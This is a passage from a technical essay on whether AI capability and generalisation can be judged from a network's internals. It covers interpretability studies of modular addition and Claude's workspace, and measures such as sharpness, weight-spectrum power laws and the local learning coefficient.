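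Later work makes a single optimum look less likely. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters first on 164 million tokens generated by automata whose rules are small random neural networks, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The extra stage improved the models' predictions of ordinary text by around 4 to 6 per cent in most tests, and it worked better than starting with ten times as much natural language.

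The gains in reasoning were modest. A model solved 37.9 per cent of school mathematics problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 36.6 per cent. On a broader set of reasoning tasks with four attempts, the score rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. A gain on one coding test was not statistically significant.

The best level of complexity depended on what the models learned next. Models that went on to learn code did best with automata whose output compressed to 30 to 40 per cent of its original size. For web text, the best automata had output that compressed to at least half its original size. The code itself compresses to about 32 per cent and the web text to 60 or 70 per cent, so Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the synthetic data to that of the target data. If they are right, the best level of complexity varies with the target, and no single setting produces general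 intelligence.

### From modes of operation to rankings of models

A measure that separates reasoning from repetition in GPT-2 won't necessarily give higher values to more capable models. Similarly, people's pulses are faster when they run than when they sleep, but fitter people often have a slower pulse at rest. The experiments above don't establish that such a measure can rank models by capability, because none of them measured many models under the same conditions and checked the ranking against tasks that none of the models had seen.

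*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models by their uncertainty and the geometry of their activations. It uses prompts without answer labels, so the outputs don't need to be graded. The rankings are broadly stable when the number of prompts changes, and some of the measures correlate strongly with performance on related tasks. The measures are only loosely dynamical, because they mostly describe the shape of the activations rather than how a disturbance grows or fades.

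Models with similar benchmark scores can have very different profiles, which *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* presents as an advantage of profiling. These differences could reflect abilities that the benchmarks miss, or they could be unrelated to ability. Only further tests of what the models can do would show which differences matter.

An internal measure that tracks performance within one model may not explain differences between models. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) follows the gradients, the corrections that adjust a network's weights during training, in two families of models. Within individual models, some measures of how these corrections spread correlated strongly with how well the model predicted text. The study then compared how the internal measures and performance changed with model size. Across 125 points, the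 correlation between the two trends was about −0.10, too weak to distinguish from chance. Many quantities change steadily as a model improves during training, so finding one that tracks progress within a run is much easier than finding one that also explains why a larger model does better than a smaller one.

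## Can interpretability show whether an answer comes from a general method?

Hurst exponents and separation times describe activations as signals, regardless of what the activations represent, so they can't show whether a network that answers 85 to "47 + 38" looked the sum up or worked it out. Interpretability research addresses that question more directly by examining a trained network's weights and activations to explain its behaviour.

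### Probes, patching and attribution graphs

A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some fact from another network's activations. The fact could be whether a sum requires a carry from the units to the tens, as 47 + 38 does and 47 + 31 doesn't. A researcher could record a network's activations for thousands of sums, label each sum by whether it needs a carry, and train a probe on most of them. If the probe then labels the remaining sums correctly, the activations contain information about the carry.

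The network may not use that information, though. The digits 7 and 8 already determine that there is a carry, so a flexible enough probe could compute the carry itself. A probe also tests only for the property the researcher had in mind, so it would miss a method nobody had thought of.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs 47 + 31, which has no carry, and saves the activations that seem to represent the carry. She then runs 47 + 38, which does have one, and overwrites the same activations with the saved ones. If later layers rely on them, the answer should fall from 85 to 75. If it stays at 85, the network may not use those activations, or it may compute the carry in two places, so that changing one makes no difference. Patching can also create a combination of activations that no input would produce, which makes the result hard to interpret.

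Researchers often can't tell which activations to patch, because a network can represent more features than it has units, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. They therefore train a second network to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An attribution graph then estimates how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that these dictionaries take a lot of compute to train and that someone still has to interpret each feature. An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, so a graph for 47 + 38 doesn't show that the network adds 52 and 29 in the same way. A researcher would need to know that before calling the method general.

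### A network that adds on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the most complete explanations of a trained network, though the network is very small. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

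Adding modulo 113 is like moving the hand of a clock with 113 hours, and the trained network works in a very similar way. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles, and finds the answer whose angle matches the total. It does this on five clocks, each with a different frequency k. On each clock, one hour moves the hand through an angle w = 360° × k ÷ 113.

The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. Its embedding, the step that turns each input into a list of numbers, supplies them for w × a and w × b. The attention and feed-forward steps then combine them according to two trigonometric identities:

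cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

The output step uses a third identity to score each possible answer, c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

A cosine equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only for the correct answer. But on any one clock, some wrong answers score very close to 1, so the network adds the scores from all five clocks. The table below shows the scores for 60 + 70 with each clock weighted equally, although the network's own weights differ somewhat.

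| Frequency | Score for 17 (correct) | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The clock with frequency 14 can barely distinguish 17 from 25, but the total separates them easily.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When they replaced the real scores with that sum, the loss (the penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability) fell from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8, so the formula did slightly better than the network it describes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing every frequency except those five improved it. When they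 removed the ten directions in the feed-forward activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

This is strong evidence that the answers come from a general method, since one formula covers every pair, including the 70 per cent the network never saw in training. The test accuracy had already shown that the network wasn't just recalling training answers. The analysis also shows what the method is and how far it extends. The network has no input for the number 113, so the method is general only across 12,769 sums, not many more than the 10,000 in the table.

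### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues then used the explanation to follow the network through training. They defined two measures:

restricted loss = loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output scores

excluded loss = loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed

Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so a network that relies on them should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss. A network that uses the clocks should show the opposite.

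For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. So the general method was forming for thousands of passes before the test results improved. The test loss fell suddenly only in the last phase, as weight decay, a training rule that keeps weights small, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised solution had been interfering with the general one.

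This is the best case so far for examining a network's internals. Versions of the network from the start and end of the middle phase would have had similar test results but used quite different methods. However, Nanda and colleagues calculated both measures from the network's output scores, so anyone who could see its score for every possible answer to every pair could do the same without the weights. Examining the internals helped them see which frequencies mattered and why. A defender of the behavioural view could fairly say that the behaviour had changed and that accuracy was too crude a measure to show it.

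The measures also require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and they don't predict when the jump will happen. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that takes images of numbers as input and generates an image of the answer.

### Addition by rules of thumb

Large language models don't seem to add using a single general method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each favour certain answers. For example, one unit raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05" above those of all other numbers. The researchers label it with two rules, one for answers that match the pattern 005 and one for answers from 4 to 6.

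*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar example from a 2025 study of Claude, Anthropic's language model. When Claude added 36 and 59, it relied partly on a rule that about 40 plus about 50 is about 92. One more rule, that 6 + 9 ends in 5, would be enough to get the exact answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

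This combination would get every two-digit sum right if the estimate were always off by less than five. With ten-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be that close on a total in the billions, so longer sums should distinguish this combination from the schoolbook method.

Rules of thumb and general methods differ in degree. The table of 10,000 sums amounts to 10,000 rules that each cover one case, the schoolbook method covers every case with a few rules, and rules of thumb fall somewhere in between. It therefore makes more sense to ask how many cases each rule covers than whether a method is general.

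Kumar and colleagues also describe a network that learned the board game Othello from sequences of moves. Other researchers found the state of the board in its activations, which suggests that it understood the game. Researchers later found that the network kept track of the board using many local rules. One rule changes three squares only if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Finding the board in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the network updates it by a general method.

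Kumar and colleagues call such representations fractured because the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled when things that should be independent interfere with each other. In their example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered 9 in all three trials when asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but 10 in all three when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese.

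GPT-4 gets such questions right. Kumar and colleagues say that its pieces may have merged into a single procedure, or that it may have enough of them to cover the common cases. Each question was tried only three times, which is not much evidence. Even if wrong answers are a sign of fracture, a fractured model may also give right answers, so no amount of questioning can show that a model is free of it. Someone would have to find the procedures inside the model and check whether it uses the same one for pencils and chickens.

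### The same picture, drawn two ways

The structural view would be easiest to test with two networks that behave alike but work differently inside. The closest real example is a pair of networks that produce the same image of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues used networks that compute a pixel's colour from its position. Running one on every pixel produces an image that shows all of the network's outputs on that grid. A researcher can also plot each hidden unit's activations as an image to see how the picture builds up.

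One of the two networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the software altered the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. The site set no target. Among the skull's ancestors, left-right symmetry appeared early, then something like a face, and later the skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it computed. For the second network, they gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it on the skull's pixels by stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.

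The two images look identical, but the networks' hidden units are very different. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Kumar and colleagues describe this as close to a unified, factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate. In the trained network, the hidden units show a disorderly patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the final output.

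They then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, another made the skull wink, and the picture remained recognisably a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always broke the symmetry and distorted the image. The researchers chose the examples that showed each network at its best and also published the rest. To check whether the trained network had some order that varying single weights would miss, they also varied the weights in random directions, and found much the same contrast.

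*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but different under intervention, much like the shrinking and circling systems, which behave alike until someone pushes them. But the two networks might also give different outputs if a tester asked for points between the pixels or outside the frame, just as the two adding programs do for 100 + 1.

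Comparing the networks by varying their weights also favours the bred network, because Picbreeder's visitors chose among altered copies. A network whose altered copies still looked good was more likely to leave descendants. The trained network was not selected in this way. The experiment shows that two networks can draw the same picture with very different internal organisation, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary training generally produces worse organisation.

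Neither network is intelligent, since each can only draw one skull. Kumar and colleagues think the difference affects what a network could learn next. If small changes to the weights produce other plausible faces, a new face should be easy to learn. This is a prediction about behaviour, so someone who holds the behavioural view could accept it. Chollet's measure might also detect the difference, because it scores learning.

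Later papers have begun to look for such effects. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) claims that well-organised networks are better at keeping old skills while they learn new ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a second training objective meant to produce unified representations, and reports that a transformer then needs far fewer steps to grok modular division. Kumar and colleagues' argument depends on a link between structure and speed of learning, though an added objective could speed up learning for other reasons.

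### A shared workspace in Claude

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same disorder as the trained skull network. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a part of Claude that looks more unified.

The Jacobian lens estimates which words a given activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, the method computes the Jacobian from its activations to the last layer's, then averages it over positions and over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by this average, and then by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt, although averaging Jacobians can give misleading eigenvalues.

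For example, they gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens gave "spider" a high score, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer went from 8 to 6. Block's table would have nothing to swap, since it goes straight from question to answer.

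The table below shows how often such swaps put the expected new answer first.

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The unspoken step in 50 two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| The same, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| In 90 such questions, the part of a concept's representation that the lens can express in words | 61% |
| The rest of that representation | 28% |
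| The rest, with the words the lens finds held fixed | 6% |
| One concept across 16 kinds of question, 192 trials | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | 53% |

In the 90-question experiment, Gurnee and colleagues obtained each concept's representation without using the lens and then split it into two parts. The part that can be expressed in words using the lens typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but it had most of the effect on the answer.

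The trials with 16 kinds of question are the most relevant to generality. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the researchers made the same swap each time, replacing the model's representation of France with its representation of China. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. If it had a separate representation of France for each kind of question, one swap couldn't change all three answers. Kumar and colleagues' ideal of a unified representation requires this kind of reuse.

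But even at double strength, nearly half of the 192 swaps failed. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, which is a problem because a general method would be easiest to recognise in arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may handle small numbers elsewhere or that the lens may not pick them up well. In one example with larger numbers, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer, 49, in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

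Gurnee and colleagues compare these findings to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that the brain's many specialised processes can all read. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. A workspace is relevant to intelligence because it lets a system use one piece of information for many purposes, including new ones. However, sharing a representation of China doesn't make the processes that use it general. The capital of China is a memorised fact, and the swap would work just as well if the model looked up the capital in a table of countries.

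They also tested what the model could do without the workspace, by removing the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the most extensive removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero and worsened translation, summarising and analogies. It hardly changed scores on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

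Anthropic wrote in its summary that without the workspace Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which seems too strong given how well it could still reason in writing. The MMLU result may be more useful. The intact and altered models would look equally able on that test, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can combine facts without writing out the steps. Two-step questions, which are an ordinary behavioural test, easily distinguish the two models.

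Outsiders can check only some of this because the Claude models are closed. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Partial and competing explanations

The word directions that Gurnee and colleagues studied account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. The lens can directly identify only concepts that have a single token, and it shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. For example, it could show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active without showing whether the model links the eight legs to the spider. Some of the lens's readings make no sense to the researchers.

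Finding a general method in the examined part of a model doesn't show that the method alone produced the answer. Midway through training, Nanda and colleagues' network contained both a general method for modular addition and memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests that only these two matter for modular addition, but we can't assume that language models are that simple.

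Even a complete examination of a network might not yield a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the activations.

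Suppose a network has two inputs and outputs 1 when one is on and the other is off. One hidden unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the network outputs 1 when the first unit is active and the second is not. One researcher might say the network checks whether exactly one input is on, and another might say it checks whether an odd number are on. These rules agree for two inputs. They disagree when three inputs are all on, but the network has no third input, so nothing inside it determines which of the two general rules it follows.

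The disagreement matters less when every explanation that survives testing is equally general. Networks trained on modular addition with different settings can learn different circuits, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they all share one abstract algorithm. If so, researchers could disagree about the details and still agree that the network isn't using a lookup table. Language models are much harder to assess this way because nobody can list all the candidate explanations, let alone compare how general they are.

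### From one mechanism to general intelligence

A finding about a mechanism bears on intelligence only if intelligence depends on mechanisms of that kind. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) contrasts behaviourist and functionalist accounts of understanding, a distinction close to the one between the behavioural and structural views. A functionalist could count it as evidence that Claude understands if an internal representation of "spider", absent from its output, leads it to the answer 8. Nguyen also treats intelligence as a collection of features, including learning, planning, abstraction and efficiency, so evidence of general methods would cover only some of them.

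The generality of a method is also different from the generality of a system. The modular-addition network has the clearest general method found in these studies, but it can only add numbers below 113. Claude may add by rules of thumb, but it can also translate, summarise and solve mathematical problems. To estimate what share of a model's abilities depend on general methods, an assessor would need a list of abilities, a weight for each, and an explanation of each.

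Nanda and colleagues say that analyzing one task in a one-layer network took a lot of manual work. They think larger models will need automated methods and progress measures that don't depend on the task. A statistic computed from the whole network would save much of that work, but it wouldn't identify the method behind any particular answer.

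## Can numbers computed from weights and activations predict generalisation?

Researchers have spent years looking for statistics of a whole network that predict generalisation, mostly in networks that classify images. They judge a statistic by how well it ranks a set of trained networks by their accuracy on new images. The statistic is computed only from the networks' weights, their activations and sometimes the training data. This is the closest established practice to rating a system without a test set.

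Training accuracy can't do the job. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, cite an earlier finding that a deep network can fit its training images almost perfectly even when their labels are random. Such a network has in effect memorised a table, and on new images it will do no better than chance. The quantity to predict is therefore

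generalisation gap = accuracy on the training data − accuracy on new data

A small gap alone is not a sign of ability, because a network that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero. Researchers therefore compare only networks that score close to 100 per cent on their training data. Among those, a smaller gap means higher accuracy on new images.

### Forty measures and ten thousand networks

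Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven design and training settings, such as the network's depth, its width and the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights), giving each three values. They trained a network for each of the 3^7, or 2,187, combinations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With repeats and a second set of images, they trained more than 10,000 networks, and they tested about 40 measures.

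They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is the expected result of guessing, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. They also calculated τ separately for small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. This keeps a measure from scoring well by detecting only one setting. For example, a measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise guessed would get an overall τ of 0.36 but an average of only 0.11.

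| Measure | Overall τ | Average τ, one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Margin between the right answer and the runner-up on training images | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| For comparison: the true gap plus random noise of about 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

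Sharpness is how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights. The researchers look for the most damaging direction in which to shift the weights and measure how far they can shift them before the network misclassifies more than 10 per cent of the training images. The best version scales the shift to the size of each weight, so rescaling a ReLU chain should hardly affect it. This version's overall τ of 0.484 means it put 74 per cent of pairs in the right order. Path norm, which adds up the strength of every route from input to output, put 69 per cent in the right order.

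The spectral bound comes from a mathematical guarantee and depends on the most that each layer can stretch its input, multiplied over all the layers. A small value is supposed to ensure a small generalisation gap. In these experiments, networks with smaller values usually had larger gaps, so the bound ordered only 23 per cent of pairs of networks correctly. Reversing its ranking would have given a higher overall τ than sharpness achieved, but Jiang and colleagues found that most of the bound's predictive power came from tracking depth.

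Sharpness isn't a purely internal measure, because computing it requires labelled training images and repeated checks of the altered network's answers. The method resembles Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the two skulls, in which they changed weights and watched what happened to the picture.

### Good on average, wrong in particular cases

A measure's average accuracy can hide a systematic failure. Suppose a measure always predicts the effect of nine kinds of change correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. If each kind is tested equally often, the measure is right 90 per cent of the time, even though it does worse than chance on the tenth kind.

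Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked for failures of this kind. They tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each comparison was between two designs that differed in one respect, such as a depth of 3 versus 4. They trained each design ten times from different random starting points, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison. They discarded comparisons where the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. In total, they made about 1.6 million ranking evaluations.

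Each of the 24 measures got every pair wrong in at least one comparison. Most measures handled changes in the amount of training data well, though some increased with more data while the error fell. Changes in depth were much harder. A measure related to sharpness did well when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. The width experiments showed little because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter.

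The two studies also disagree about averages. For changes in depth on CIFAR-10, the path norm had a τ of 0.93 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, while Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than a coin toss. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the networks in the earlier study used dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, while most of their own did not. So changing how networks are trained, even with the same images and the same kind of task, may be enough to make a very good predictor useless.

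They explain how this can happen using a simpler case, a linear classifier, which sorts points by which side of a line they fall on. Doubling all its weights changes none of its answers, yet a valid bound on its error depends on the size of the weights. The bound works because the training rule picks larger weights when the classes are hard to separate. If someone rescales the weights after training, the number computed from their size changes but the error doesn't.

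Judging a measure by its worst case is harsh when there are thousands of cases, and Dziugaite and colleagues don't expect any theory to survive every change. They use the failures to find the range in which a measure works, and some measures were fairly reliable across 90 per cent of the comparisons on SVHN. But a measure of general intelligence would have to compare systems that differ in architecture, data and training at once, so it would soon fall outside the range where it works. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are still fragile.

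### The 2020 competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, turned the task into a contest. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, meant to be higher for networks with larger gaps. The code ran on the organisers' servers without internet access. The contest used eight collections of networks, covering several designs and sets of images. Entrants could download two for practice, two more decided the public leaderboard, and the last four, which only the organisers had seen, decided the winner.

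An entry's score was the information its ranking gave about the true ranking, as a share of the maximum possible. In the simplest case, ordering 60 per cent of pairs correctly scores 0.03, 75 per cent scores 0.19, and 90 per cent scores 0.53. The score ignores direction, so ordering 90 per cent of pairs the wrong way round would also score 0.53. The organisers calculated the score with different settings held fixed and kept the lowest result, so that no entry could win just by detecting depth.

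Sharpness did poorly under this scoring. In *explain the baseline behavior*, a post on the competition's forum, a participant reported running the organisers' sharpness code and getting 0.104 on one practice collection and 0.005 on the other. By the same arithmetic, those scores correspond to ordering roughly 69 and 54 per cent of pairs correctly. They come from one person's run of a baseline, which may not have been the best version of sharpness.

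Natekar and Sharma won. They started from the idea that a network should generalise well if it represents objects of the same class in similar ways, as the human visual system seems to. One of their measures, the Davies–Bouldin index, compares how spread out the activations are within each class with how far apart the classes are. For two classes it is

index = (spread of class A + spread of class B) ÷ distance between their centres

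If each class has a spread of 1 and the centres are 10 apart, the index is 0.2. If the centres are 4 apart, the index is 0.5, and the network should generalise less well. Multiplying every activation in the layer by ten leaves the index unchanged, which makes it easier to compare networks of different shapes. The result depends on the layer. Middle and deeper layers gave the best scores on the practice collections, but Natekar and Sharma found the first layer most suitable for comparing networks with different designs.

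Another of their measures blends two training images of the same class, such as two cats, and checks whether the network still classifies the result as a cat. They also tried blending the activations inside the network, but blending the images predicted generalisation better. The image version is a small behavioural test on synthetic inputs. It uses only the network's outputs, so it isn't an internal measure.

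After the contest, Jiang, Natekar and colleagues (2021) still wrote in *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* that the usual theories of learning do not satisfactorily explain why deep learning works.

### Power laws in the weights

People who download a trained model often have neither its training data nor a suitable test. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, propose a method that requires only the weights. For each layer, they take the matrix of weights W, with N rows, and compute

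X = Wᵀ W ÷ N

This matrix measures how similar the columns of W are to one another. For example, if W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then X has rows (12.5, 10) and (10, 12.5), and its eigenvalues are 22.5 and 2.5. If the two columns had the same lengths but were orthogonal, both eigenvalues would be 12.5. A few very large eigenvalues therefore indicate that many weights in the layer follow a shared pattern.

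A real layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues. Martin and colleagues fit a power law to the largest ones, so that the number of eigenvalues near a value λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A small exponent α means that the tail is heavy and very large eigenvalues are fairly common. The standard estimate for n eigenvalues, if the tail has no upper limit, is

α = 1 + n ÷ (sum of ln(λ ÷ smallest λ in the tail))

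If an imaginary layer A has five eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their logarithms add up to 6.93 and α is 1 + 5 ÷ 6.93, or 1.72. If layer B has eigenvalues of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, α is 3.10. According to the theory behind the method, a smaller α indicates a better-trained layer, with values around 2 going with good generalisation and values well above 6 suggesting that a layer has learned too little for its size.

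The exponents can be combined into a single number for the network by taking their plain average, which is 2.41 here, or by first multiplying each exponent by the logarithm of its layer's largest eigenvalue. With base-10 logarithms, the weighted values are 2.07 for layer A and 1.48 for layer B, which average 1.78. Lower is supposed to be better in both versions, so layer A looks better on the plain exponent and layer B on the weighted one. If the two layers form a ReLU chain, multiplying A's weights by ten and dividing B's by ten lowers the weighted average to 0.40 without changing the network's outputs.

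Martin and colleagues compared the weighted exponent with the published accuracies of several families of image classifiers, and with a simpler measure, the logarithm of each layer's largest eigenvalue. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. τ is given as an absolute value.

| Family | Models | Weighted exponent: R² | Weighted exponent: τ | Largest eigenvalue: R² | Largest eigenvalue: τ |
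|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These figures are impressive for a method that uses no images. But three of the four families have six models or fewer, and a random ordering of four models has a 1 in 24 chance of being exactly right. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, the shallowest model is the least accurate and the deepest is the most accurate, so counting layers would also identify the best and worst models. The ResNet-1K result is the most convincing because that family has the most models and the exponent predicts accuracy clearly better than the simpler measure does.

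Martin and colleagues advise caution when comparing models with very different architectures, because the typical pattern of exponents differs between families. Their wider survey doesn't show how often the method fails. It drew on more than 400 models, but its summary covers only 108, all from architectures where the measure rose with the error, as the theory predicts, and excluding those with the opposite trend makes any average look better.

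They also applied the method to OpenAI's early language models. The original GPT and GPT-2 small have the same number of layers, but GPT-2 small was trained on a larger and better set of text. A lower exponent is supposed to indicate a better model, yet the weighted exponent is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small. The plain exponents rank this pair correctly, because many of GPT's are unusually large, with some as high as 12, while GPT-2 small's are all 6 or below. The weighted exponent works better among the bigger versions of GPT-2, where it falls from 9.74 to 7.67 and then 7.17 as size increases, while the plain average barely changes (3.82, 3.97 and 3.81). A user would therefore have to know whether a model was poorly trained before choosing which measure to use, even though the measure is supposed to reveal this.

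*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trains a second model to predict a network's accuracy from its weights, rather than deriving the connection from theory. The paper uses a collection of 120,000 image classifiers trained on four sets of images. Predictors given simple statistics of the weights reached an R² above 0.98, and some could rank networks trained on images the predictors had no information about.

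A high R² is easier to get when the networks differ widely in accuracy. If accuracies are spread evenly between 20 and 80 per cent, a predictor with a typical error of 2 points has an R² of about 0.99, but it would be useless for choosing among networks that all score between 78 and 80. The predictors also have to be trained on networks of known accuracy. It is feasible to train enough small image classifiers for this, but not 120,000 frontier language models.

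### Flat directions and dimension

The local learning coefficient measures how many ways there are to change a network's weights without making it noticeably worse. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced it as a measure of a network's effective complexity. It starts from the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount c of the network's own loss. As c shrinks, so does the volume, roughly as

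V(c) ∝ c^λ

and the exponent λ (not an eigenvalue here) is the coefficient. Some small cases show how it behaves:

| Loss near its minimum | Settings within c of the minimum | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | a line of length 2 × c^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | a disc of area π × c | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ having no effect | a strip of width 2 × c^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | a line of length 2 × c^(1/4) | 1/4 |

Each weight with an ordinary effect adds a half to the coefficient, a weight with only a slight effect adds less, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. A network with a million weights can therefore have a fairly low coefficient if most changes to them make no difference. Rescaling a weight changes the size of the region but not the exponent, so the coefficient does not share the problem of the weighted power-law measure.

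Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that the coefficient comes from, gives a reason to expect networks with a low coefficient to generalise well. Under certain conditions, a learner that averages over all plausible weights has an expected excess error of about λ ÷ n after n examples, where λ is the coefficient. Ordinary training settles on one set of weights instead, so the result may not apply to it. Lau and colleagues report evidence that the coefficient reflects how training methods affect a network's complexity, but this doesn't show that it can rank networks by their accuracy on new data.

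Estimating the coefficient also takes a lot of computation, because the usual method has to explore the surrounding weights for a long time. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that needs only a few samples. This measure can use the change in the network's output probabilities instead of the loss, so it also works for networks whose training has not reached a minimum.

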